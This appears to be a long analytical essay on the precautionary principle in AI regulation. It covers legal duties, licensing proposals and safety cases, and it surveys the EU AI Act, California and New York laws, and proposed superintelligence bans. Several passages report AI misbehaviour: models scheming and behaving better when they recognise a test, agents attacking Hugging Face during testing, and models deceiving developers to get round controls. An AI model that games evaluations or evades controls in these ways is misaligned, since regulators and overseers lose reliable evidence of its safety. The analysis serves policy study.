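The natural repair is to require that threats be realistic and not just imaginable, as Gardiner did. This rules out the sillier cases but not the two above. Pandemics happen, and AI already contributes to biology. Druzin and colleagues, who support regulation, describe an arms race in which no company or country can safely stop alone. A halt that only careful countries observed could let careless ones take the lead. When both sides can cite a plausible catastrophe, a government needs to know which is more likely, but the argument starts from the premise that nobody can tell.

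Modest measures avoid this problem more easily than drastic ones. It is hard to imagine a plausible way that cutting a test environment off from the internet, or making companies report break-ins, could cause a global disaster. The argument therefore gives the most support to precautions that don't risk causing a catastrophe themselves, and the least to a long general halt, to which Manson's problem fully applies.

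### From an argument to a legal duty

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal obligation to act on this reasoning. They start with a 2011 ruling in which a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to states' general duty of due diligence. Under that ruling, a state that sponsors seabed mining must take appropriate measures when there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the scientific evidence is insufficient. From this and other rulings, they infer that precaution can require a state to act, not just excuse it for acting.

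The paper also draws on human rights law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to life, and in 2019 the UN committee that monitors it wrote that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if nobody dies. The same document endorsed a precautionary approach to environmental threats. The European Court of Human Rights has applied a duty to protect life to dangerous activities such as a waste site close to people's homes, and the paper argues that AI development belongs in the same group. Human rights law does not bind companies directly, but on this view a state would have to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of developers on its territory. It would also be responsible for threats to people abroad. This would matter a good deal in practice, because a few countries host nearly all frontier developers.

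Each step has a weak point, and the paper's notes report several of them. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that in general international law the principle applies only to the environment. The chamber that ruled on seabed mining spoke only of a trend towards making the precautionary approach part of customary law.

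The human rights step also has difficulties. When a particular person is in danger, the European Court asks whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate" risk to life. Druzin and colleagues consider that test too narrow for threats to society as a whole, but a court that applied it to AI would be unlikely to find a breach. They also rely on a case in which the UN committee considered the danger that rising seas posed to Torres Strait Islanders 10 to 15 years ahead. The committee did not find that Australia had violated the right to life, partly because there was still time to act. The committee's general comments are influential but do not bind states, and none of the rulings the paper relies on concerns AI.

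The argument from irreversible harm does not itself justify moving the burden of proof to developers, but the paper also offers a reason to do so. In 1995 a judge of the International Court of Justice, dissenting in a case about French nuclear tests, observed that the party creating a danger usually holds most of the information about it. AI developers likewise control the models, the training records and the logs of what went wrong. This is a good practical reason, and OpenAI's decision to open its records to outside investigators shows how much depends on the developer's cooperation. It has little legal support so far. The International Court of Justice said in 2010, in a dispute over pulp mills on the River Uruguay, that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse the burden of proof, and Druzin and colleagues concede that their reading lacks sufficient international support.

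## What developers would have to do under precautionary rules

Before a burden of proof can have any practical effect, lawmakers must decide what developers have to show, to whom and when. Since 2016, scholars have variously proposed that the government license finished AI models, the work of building them, or the engineers who do that work.

### From accident investigators to an approval agency

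In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman made one of the milder proposals, a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled on the American board that investigates plane crashes. It would review the plans for important systems, monitor them in use and investigate serious failures. Crash investigators have made flying much safer, but they learn mostly from crashes, so a board like theirs would help less against a disaster that must not happen even once.

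The lawyer Andrew Tutt went further in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, and Tutt wanted a similar agency for certain complex and dangerous algorithms. Developers would have to show that these algorithms were safe and effective for their intended use, and that they had taken adequate steps against harmful misuse. Such pre-release approval puts the strong version of the precautionary principle into practice. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI, also called for an approval system like the FDA's, as Shibu (2026) reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI*.

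In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) considered licensing for general-purpose models. A developer would need one licence to offer a frontier model widely, and possibly another to build it. Anderljung and colleagues thought licences were justified only for the riskiest activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and milder rules look inadequate. They warned that licensing might be too heavy a burden for the models of 2023. The paper's 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although their employers did not necessarily endorse it.

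*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) proposes licensing engineers instead of products. Engineers would need standardised training and proof of competence before they could build commercial AI, and would have to follow binding technical and ethical standards developed by their profession. An engineer who made basic errors in a medical system would commit malpractice and could lose their licence. Sharma's example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some within four weeks. Later studies found basic errors in how these tools were trained or tested, and judged none of them ready for patients. A licensed engineer might well have refused to release one. But licensing works best where a profession already knows what good practice is. The profession largely lacks that knowledge for frontier models, so an engineer could follow every standard and still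 release a model with an ability nobody had thought to look for.

The United States may choose something less strict than the FDA model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026) says the industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body could still require tests before release, though developers would probably have more influence over the choice of tests.

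### Where the comparison with medicines fails

*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for AI approval, recounts how an American company in 1937 sold a liquid antibacterial drug after checking its flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. The drug contained a chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The poisoning led Congress to require companies, from the following year, to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The FDA had 60 days to object, and if it did nothing, the company could go ahead. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress also required trials of effectiveness and made companies wait for FDA approval. This clearly shifted the burden of proof, because a company could no longer sell a drug just because the FDA had not objected.

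A drug company today starts with laboratory studies of dose and toxicity. It then asks permission to test the drug on people and normally runs three phases of trials, each of which can take from a few months to four years. The later trials measure an endpoint, which is an outcome the company has fixed in advance, such as survival after five years. FDA experts then take six to ten months to decide. They do not require proof that the drug is harmless, and they approve chemotherapy that makes patients very ill because untreated cancer is worse. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, presents this system as an example of the precautionary principle. The system is workable because it requires much less than certainty that a drug is safe.

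Drug trials can meet that standard because they fix the dose, the kind of patient and the endpoint, but a general-purpose model has no equivalent limits. One person asks it about Latin grammar, while another lets it run for a week with access to a company's servers. A tester would need an endpoint that covers both, and no one can measure whether a model is harmless in every use people think of. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

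Models also change more than medicines do. A tablet contains the same molecule 20 years after approval, but developers update models repeatedly, and users can make them more capable by connecting them to new tools or sometimes just by prompting them better. In 2022 researchers found that models solved more problems when prompted to reason step by step, so users could get better results from models already on the market without any change to the models themselves.

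AI models also put different people at risk than drugs do. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, and patients in a drug trial have agreed to take part, but a cyberattack can harm people who never used the model that helped the attacker. A model can also lead to harm before its release, unlike an unapproved drug sitting in a warehouse. Thieves can copy an unreleased model, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during testing, so an agency that examined only finished products would have acted too late to prevent that attack.

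In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell concluded that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly, partly because the product is hard to define and partly because its harms are so uncertain. They thought better tests and experience with other AI rules could make approval more practical. AEI would rather regulate specific applications. That would work for a model that reads X-rays, but it would do little about a general chatbot whose users do not say what they are using it for.

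### One model from plan to withdrawal

*Certified Safe* takes its procedure mainly from aircraft certification, which fits AI better than drug approval does. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) deals with a manufacturer from the first design onwards, and both sides agree in advance on what the tests must show. Under a strict regime of this kind, a developer planning to train a model over four months and then sell access to it would have obligations before training began.

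Before training a model, a developer would have to tell the regulator how much computing power it intends to use, and apply for authorisation if the amount is above a set threshold. In *Certified Safe*, the application covers the model's design and data, a training schedule, safety measures, data-centre security, and a forecast of the model's abilities at various points in training. A board of officials and independent experts checks the forecast. A developer that overestimates the model's abilities ends up paying for safeguards it does not need, while one that underestimates them risks having to stop training partway through.

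Requiring a licence to develop a model, not just to release it, is the most intrusive step. Anderljung and colleagues explain that a licence at release might not be enough because thieves could steal the model earlier. Developers also use unreleased models internally and give outside testers access, so a model may affect the world well before its launch. There are precedents. American law requires special certificates for experimental aircraft, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and submit to inspections.

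The regulator would require tests on the copies of a model that developers routinely save during training. Suppose a developer forecast that its model would solve 30 to 40 per cent of a set of hacking exercises by the end of the first month, and it solved 65 per cent. The developer would have to revise its forecast and probably tighten security. If the model already matched the world's best after a third of its training and was still improving quickly, the board could order a pause.

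Testers would look for abilities such as designing biological weapons, carrying out serious cyberattacks or deceiving the people in control. Anderljung and colleagues would count an ability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk compared with having no access, so providing a recipe that anyone can find in a library would count for little.

The regulator draws up a list of requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment for each. In aviation, such a list can be very specific. Emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after a landing, and a twin-engine plane must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent at a certain stage of take-off. Regulators add conditions for unusual designs, and the Airbus A380 had 32. Nobody has an equivalent list for AI. *Certified Safe* says the requirements should be specific, testable and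 together comprehensive, but acknowledges that these aims conflict. A model could pass every test on a precise list and still be dangerous in a way the list doesn't cover.

**The decision to release.** The developer submits its test results and a safety case, a structured argument that the model is acceptably safe in a stated use. Anderljung and colleagues suggest four possible outcomes:

- If severe harm is extremely unlikely, the developer may release the model without special restrictions.
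- If the tests find no severe risk but leave significant doubt, the developer may release it with careful monitoring, for perhaps a year, and limits on who may receive a copy.
- If some uses are dangerous and others safe, the developer must add safeguards such as identity checks on customers.
- If the developer cannot reliably reduce a severe risk, it may not release the model, must protect it from theft and should consider deleting it.

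A model that helps design vaccines but could also predict which viruses would evade them belongs in the third group. The regulator might let a few vetted laboratories use it first and admit more customers if nothing goes wrong. This staged release gives the regulator evidence from real use while relatively few people have access.

Anderljung and colleagues would have developers repeat a lighter assessment regularly, for example every three months, and before every major update. Developers would also collect incident reports and be able to withdraw a model at short notice. The FAA used a comparable power in early 2024, when it grounded Boeing 737-9 MAX aircraft for inspection. But a recall order achieves very little once people have downloaded the model.

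A power to recall models gives a regulator less control than a power to approve them. *Certified Safe* overstates the similarity when it argues that a regulator with recall power is an approval regulator in all but name because it effectively decides what goes on sale. A regulator normally needs evidence against a model to recall it, but can withhold approval until the developer produces evidence in the model's favour. If the evidence is inconclusive, the model stays on sale under a recall power but off the market under an approval requirement. A government that accepts only the weak version of the principle could therefore adopt nearly everything in this sequence, including notice, tests, incident reports and recall, without requiring permission.

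### What each trigger misses

Few people want this procedure for every model, so a regulator needs a trigger to determine which ones go through it. Anderljung and colleagues suggest starting with computing power. *Certified Safe* sets the threshold at 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, which no model had reached when the paper appeared in 2024. The main advantage of this trigger is that a developer knows the figure before training starts. Training on that scale is also hard to hide, since it requires an enormous amount of money and equipment.

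But computing power is only a rough sign of danger, and it becomes less reliable as methods improve. The best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. By late 2023, a model with 7 billion outperformed it. A fixed threshold therefore exempts increasingly capable models. It also misses small specialised systems. Researchers once told a drug-discovery program, which was far from the frontier of AI, to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and it proposed more than 40,000, including known chemical weapons.

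Rules triggered by a model's capabilities target the danger more directly. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to identify models with advanced hacking abilities through a classified set of tests. The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Developers take part voluntarily, and the government cannot block a release. A hacking test misses a model that is dangerous because of what it can do in biology. Regulators also cannot use the test to decide who needs a licence to train a model, because the model has to exist before they can test it.

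Secrecy makes such tests harder to game but also harder to criticise. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration completed its framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported a planned exemption for cheaper models that developers release openly. This spares developers with less money, but nobody can recall an open model after its release, so the exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds if irreversibility is the reason for precaution.

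A trigger based on use applies when, for example, someone puts AI into a medical device or uses it to select job applicants. It catches harms that depend on context, such as unfair hiring, which measuring computing power or testing for hacking ability would not reveal. But it misses dangers that arise before anyone has chosen a use, and it relies on users being honest about their purpose.

A sensible regulator would combine the triggers. Computing power can determine who must notify the regulator, because notification is a small burden and a false alarm does little damage. The much heavier duty to obtain approval should depend on test results, with separate rules for specialised biological models and for sensitive uses. Even *Certified Safe* would let the regulator include a model just below the threshold if its design was unusual.

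### A short safety case

British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and operators of aircraft, railways and chemical plants later adopted them. A safety case has a claim, evidence, and the part people are most tempted to skip, an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim.

Suppose the developer of the vaccine model wants to sell access to the public. It claims that doing so will not materially raise the chance that someone without training in biology makes a dangerous pathogen. The figures in this example are invented.

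| Argument | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| A filter blocks requests for dangerous help | Hired attackers made 20,000 attempts and got 12 useful answers | Real attackers may be more skilled or patient |
| A few useful answers are not enough | With the filter off, novices completed 3 of 10 stages of a harmless substitute task, against 2 without the model | The model may have held back, or the substitute may have been too hard |
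| The developer would notice and cut off an attacker | Monitors detected 188 of 200 staged attempts | An attacker could spread the questions over many accounts |

The attackers succeeded in 0.06 per cent of attempts. If a novice needed eight useful answers, the developer might raise that rate to the eighth power and report a chance of less than 1 in 10^25. That figure would be far too low, even though the test results were accurate, because the attempts are not independent. Someone who finds a trick that defeats the filter once can use it seven more times. A regulator who saw only the claim and the test results could easily miss this error. If the developer also wrote out its argument, the regulator could see the assumption of independence and challenge it.

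Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, found this omission in the work on AI. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. The three researchers, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, also think, more broadly, that safety cases for frontier AI mostly argue that a finished model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft engineers would not accept that argument. They consider an engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm, and testing is only one part of the case.

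By this standard, the developer of the vaccine model started too late. It should have considered pathogens before training, perhaps left some virology papers out of the data, recorded what danger remained, and only then added filters. It should also keep the safety case up to date until it retires the model. Otherwise it may become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms an earlier decision.

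This criticism is largely right, but the comparison with aircraft has limits. An engineer can calculate why a wing will hold, but developers cannot yet explain in comparable detail why a model behaves as it does. A record of careful decisions is therefore better evidence of the developers' care than of the model's safety. Feakins and colleagues concede that many of their field's quantitative methods may not work on such systems. For now, an AI safety case has to rely on tests more than an aircraft engineer would want.

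### Whether anyone can prove a model safe

Tests are much better at finding dangers than at ruling them out. Suppose a developer examines 10,000 conversations and finds no serious failure. By the rule of thumb used earlier, the true failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. If customers have 50 million conversations a day, that still allows up to 15,000 failures daily. A limit that high may be tolerable for rude answers, but it is useless for instructions that could start an epidemic.

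The calculation also depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as elsewhere. Feakins and colleagues cite an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, used extra training to reduce scheming (covert misbehaviour by a model) from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. The experimenters also found that models often recognised they were being tested and behaved better when they did. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test, which would make the result weaker evidence for a safety case.

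The harm from models recognizing a safety test and behaving well depends on how often they do it. Suppose one in ten models of some type is dangerous, and a test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones without ever failing a safe one. A pass lowers the chance of danger from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. If half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught recognize it and behave well, a pass lowers the chance only to about 6 per cent. The regulator can't easily tell the difference, because the certificate is the same. Models can also make the opposite mistake, as Claude Mythos 5 did in the break-ins of 2026 when it took the real internet for a simulation. Even a model that behaves well whenever it believes the consequences are real could therefore do damage by misjudging its situation.

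The most convincing evidence a developer can offer is that a model cannot do the harm in question, such as carrying out a cyberattack, even when skilled people spend weeks helping it. How the model is inclined to behave then hardly matters, but this argument stops working as models improve. The next best evidence is that outside controls would stop the model whatever it tried to do, which testers can check by deliberately making a model misbehave. Evidence that a capable model with broad access would not do harm is the weakest, because it depends on behaviour that may change when the model detects a test.

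Whether "prove it safe" amounts to a ban depends on the standard of proof. The super-strong version would ban almost any capable model, as the power-grid example showed, but most safety regulators ask for less. In Britain, the usual standard is that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that whoever creates it must keep reducing it until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it was worth. A developer could meet that standard today by showing which safeguards it had added and why it had rejected others. But the standard can allow a large risk to remain if reducing it is too expensive. British regulators therefore also treat some risks as intolerable whatever the cost of avoiding them. That requires an estimate of the risk, and there is no reliable estimate for an AI catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues note that even a negligible chance of extinction would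 make the calculated severity infinite.

In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) objects that developers now mostly set their own thresholds and decide for themselves what evidence is sufficient. A model that stays within those thresholds complies with its owner's policy, but this does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable to everyone else. Pre-release approval would give these decisions to a public authority, which is an advantage even if the authority looks at exactly the same tests.

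Developers could meet a reasonable standard for a model with modest abilities that they sell as a service and can switch off, so requiring approval need not amount to a ban. But a regulator who wanted strong evidence that a model would not cause a catastrophe would currently have to refuse any highly capable agent, or any model that anyone may download, until tests improved. Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to invest in test methods and expert staff before imposing strict licensing, and *Certified Safe* lists better tests among its most urgent recommendations. Without better tests, a new agency would have to choose between approving models on weak evidence and holding them back indefinitely.

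## How far laws and bills on AI follow the principle

Hardly any law on AI mentions the precautionary principle by name, but the answers to four questions show how far a text follows it: what harm triggers the rule, how much evidence of that harm is required, who has the burden of proof, and what a developer may not do while the matter is unresolved. The table gives the answers for the EU's AI Act, three bills from American states, and two proposals to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work.

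| Text | Harm | Evidence needed | Burden | Forbidden meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: banned practices | Threats to safety and rights | Mostly none for a given product | Authority shows that the ban applies | The practice |
| AI Act: high-risk systems | Harm to health, safety or rights | The use is on a list | Developer, who mostly assesses itself | Sale before the assessment |
| AI Act: models with systemic risk | Large-scale harm to society | Computing power above a threshold | Developer assesses; Commission must justify a recall | Nothing by default |
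| California's SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | An "unreasonable risk" | State proves a breach in court | Release at unreasonable risk |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (both 2025) | Mass casualties or $1 billion of damage | Computing power above a threshold | Developer discloses; state proves a breach | Nothing, if the developer discloses |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Loss of control, up to extinction | Experts' concern | Whoever wants to build it | Building superintelligence |
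| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026 bill) | Destruction or disempowerment of humanity | A trait that "could lead to" superintelligence | Developer, once the pause ends | Superintelligence for good, advanced AI for a time |

No law now in force in the European Union or the United States requires developers of general-purpose models to wait for a regulator to accept evidence of a model's safety before releasing it. The European rules for particular uses of AI come closest to such a requirement.

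### The three regimes of the AI Act

The AI Act became law in 2024 and covers AI that companies sell or use in the EU, apart from military systems. It describes its method as risk-based and its aim as a "high level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights, but does not name the precautionary principle. It contains three quite different sets of rules, some more precautionary than others.

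The first set bans eight practices outright and has applied since February 2025. Companies may not, for example, build facial recognition databases by scraping photographs from the internet. They also may not infer the emotions of employees and pupils, except for medical or safety reasons. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For most of these practices, nobody has to show that a particular product did any harm, because lawmakers judged the whole class in advance. One of their reasons for restricting emotion recognition was doubt about whether it works at all, since people express feelings differently across cultures and situations.

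The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation covers subliminal or deceptive techniques only if they distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to. In 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on what "significant" means. Gulotta (2026) notes in *The European Normative Response to the Data Society* that the Commission invoked the precautionary principle there for the first time in connection with AI. The Commission read the Act's aim of a high level of protection together with the treaty article that makes precaution a basis of environmental policy, and concluded that authorities should consider indirect and systemic harm as well as immediate harm.

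The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act's bans make modest use of the precautionary principle. They widen the kinds of harm that count, but an authority that wants to stop a manipulative product must still show that significant harm is likely. Under the guidelines, bruises and temporary discomfort are too minor to qualify. Gulotta, a legal scholar in Milan, would count any physical or psychological harm, and fears that pressure not to hold back the digital economy is leading the Commission to interpret the bans too leniently.

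The second set of rules, for high-risk systems, comes closer to the strong version of the principle. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes ranking job applicants, marking exams, judging creditworthiness and controlling borders. Before selling a system for one of these uses, the developer must set up a process for finding and reducing risks, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation, and make sure that a person can oversee the system. It must then complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets all the requirements. These duties apply even if nobody has ever complained about the system.

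For most uses on the list, however, the developer carries out this assessment itself. The Act allows some risk to remain if it is "acceptable", and the developer is the first to judge whether it is. National authorities check afterwards. They can act even against a system that meets every requirement if they find it dangerous, but then they need the evidence. The developer's burden of proof means much less because the developer also decides whether it has met it. Gulotta makes a similar criticism and wants national authorities to apply common benchmarks that the Commission would draw up with human rights experts and ethicists.

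The Act is openly precautionary about the evidence the Commission needs to add a use to the high-risk list. The Commission can act on harm that has already occurred or on "significant concerns" that harm is likely, and documented allegations can be enough to establish such concerns. A panel of independent scientists is supposed to warn the Commission about new dangers. Gulotta sees precautionary logic in this arrangement because it lets the EU act before anyone's rights have been violated.

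### Models with systemic risk

The third set of rules covers general-purpose models that could do large-scale damage to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model carries this "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in *Certified Safe*. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception and poses no such risk, but it has to substantiate the argument, so the burden of proof on whether the rules apply is on the developer.

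Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. It does not need permission to release the model. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026 and can make a developer restrict or recall a model, but it has to justify doing so. This is roughly the arrangement that a supporter of the weak version of the precautionary principle would choose.

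The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many of the large developers have signed, is stricter. A developer that follows it sets its own limit on systemic risk in advance and does not release a model that exceeds it. The developer must also decide who inside the company is responsible for that risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and providing assurance that the management works.

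Scholars disagree about whether these measures amount to precaution. In *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation*, Vargas and De Gregorio (2026) argue that EU digital law has moved away from the principle. They say that precaution in food and environmental law starts from scientific evidence and its gaps, whereas the AI Act and the EU's data protection law measure risk against constitutional values such as fundamental rights and democracy, and leave much of the measuring to companies. The only elements of precaution they find in the Act are the banned practices and the computing threshold for systemic risk.

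Their account fits the hiring software well. An analyst can measure whether the software rejects more women than men, but further research can't determine how much unfairness a society should tolerate. The account fits the third set of rules less well, because whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is a factual question, much like those toxicologists face. Nobody has the answer yet, so the rules use a threshold of 10^25 operations in its place.

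Gulotta wants more precaution than the Act contains. For example, she would let authorities stop deepfake tools on platforms that children use, because nobody yet knows how being the target of a fake video affects a child, and labelling the videos may not be enough. This would be a defensible use of the weak version, since the harm is plausible and the restriction narrow. But she also writes that applying the principle may mean not using a technology until it is scientifically certain that people can use it safely. That is close to the super-strong version and conflicts with the Commission's 2000 guidance, which ruled out aiming at zero risk. EU courts do not go that far either, since, as Gulotta notes, they disregard purely hypothetical risks, although they may accept weaker evidence when the value at stake is greater.

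### The postponement of 2026

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses on the list, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. When the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, its main reason was that the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready.

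The reason for the delay is fair, since developers gain little from a duty they do not know how to meet. But the delay has lasting effects, because the Act mostly exempts systems that were on the market before the duties begin, unless the developer later changes their design significantly. A company that starts selling software for ranking applicants in the autumn of 2027 may therefore never have to put it through the assessment.

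The Omnibus also added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on apps that produce fake nude pictures of real people and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. These harms already have many known victims, so the ban is more prevention than precaution. Lawmakers acted quickly on these known harms while postponing the duties meant to catch harms before they happen.

In November 2026 two EU advisory bodies, the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors and the European Group on Ethics, urged the EU not to compromise its existing legislation. In their joint statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism), they say lower-risk applications may advance faster, while deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse need stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems without relying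 on the companies that make them, and to learn from near misses.

Reversibility is already one of the Act's criteria for adding a use to the high-risk list, but there it concerns outcomes for individuals, such as whether someone can get a wrong decision corrected. The advisers ask whether the deployment itself can be reversed, which is closer to the economists' argument about option value. For general-purpose models, this would naturally lead to stricter tests before a developer lets people download a model than before it sells access to one it can switch off. The Act makes no such distinction once a model counts as a systemic risk. The EU has no obligation to follow the advisers' statement.

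### From preventing harm to disclosing it

American states have moved away from the strong version of the principle within about two years. The clearest example is Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, a Californian bill that never became law. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. It addressed "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage.

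The version of California's SB 1047 that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 let a developer avoid most of the bill's duties by determining, before training a model, that it could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not do so could still train the model, but under strict precautions. Before passing the bill in August, the legislature removed this option and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm with a duty to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in American negligence law.

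The final version of SB 1047 still prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. The bill was milder than its reputation because it left the first judgment about risk to the developer. No official would have had to approve the release, and the state's attorney general would have had to prove in court that the developer had broken the law.

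Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, though he accepted the basic idea of precaution. In his veto message, he agreed with the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered the most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, while small specialised models could turn out to be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on better evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

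A year after vetoing SB 1047, California governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by state senator Scott Wiener, which has been in force since January 2026. It keeps the earlier bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, but its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. A violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

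SB 53 does not prohibit releasing a dangerous model. It requires a company to follow its own published framework, but that framework may promise very little. The law's definition of an incident is also narrow. A developer's loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it would have to qualify as deception of this kind.

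New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, originally prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as California's SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it to follow California's SB 53. The rewritten law drops the prohibition, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

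Disclosure requirements have some value as a precaution, because a state that receives incident reports and risk assessments may later be able to use them to justify stricter rules. But they leave the burden of proof with the state, whereas the Wingspread Statement would place it on the developer.

Even these laws face a federal challenge. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. But in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and his administration has asked Congress to override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act stand unless Congress or a court decides otherwise. Some federal proposals seek to end the patchwork of state laws while adding new duties. A bill from Sen. Blackburn's office, whose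 title includes the words "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos", would also create a duty of care for chatbot developers.

A bipartisan bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would do more than either state. According to Legisletter's summary, *S. 2938*, nobody could deploy an advanced AI system without complying with a federal testing programme, and the fine for doing so would be at least $1 million a day. The programme would include secret tests and attempts to break the safeguards. According to the text on Congress.wiki, it would also have to draw up options for the government, including nationalisation, in case superintelligence became likely. Developers would have to take part in the tests and hand over what the government needs for them, but they could then release a model that did terribly in the tests, unless Congress later added a pass mark.

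### What would end a prohibition on superintelligence

The clearest strong versions of the principle in AI policy concern systems that do not exist yet. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a single sentence that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". It sets no end date, unlike the institute's 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause.

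The first condition puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build superintelligence. It is demanding but not impossible to meet, because it does not require proof that nothing will go wrong, and "broad" allows for some dissenters. But the statement does not specify whose opinion counts. If 90 per cent of AI researchers were satisfied but most of them worked for companies that hoped to build the system, critics could reasonably reject the consensus. The evidence would also be hard to get. Researchers can show that their methods control today's models, but they would have to argue that the same methods will work on a much more capable system without being allowed to build one and test them.

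The second condition is public consent, which does not depend on evidence of harm. It follows the spirit of Wingspread's requirement for an open and democratic process. One condition can easily be met without the other. Scientists largely agree that the genetically modified crops on sale are safe to eat, but many Europeans still do not want them. A prohibition with both conditions could therefore outlast the scientific doubt that justified it. People who think the public has a right to refuse a technology will see this as an advantage.

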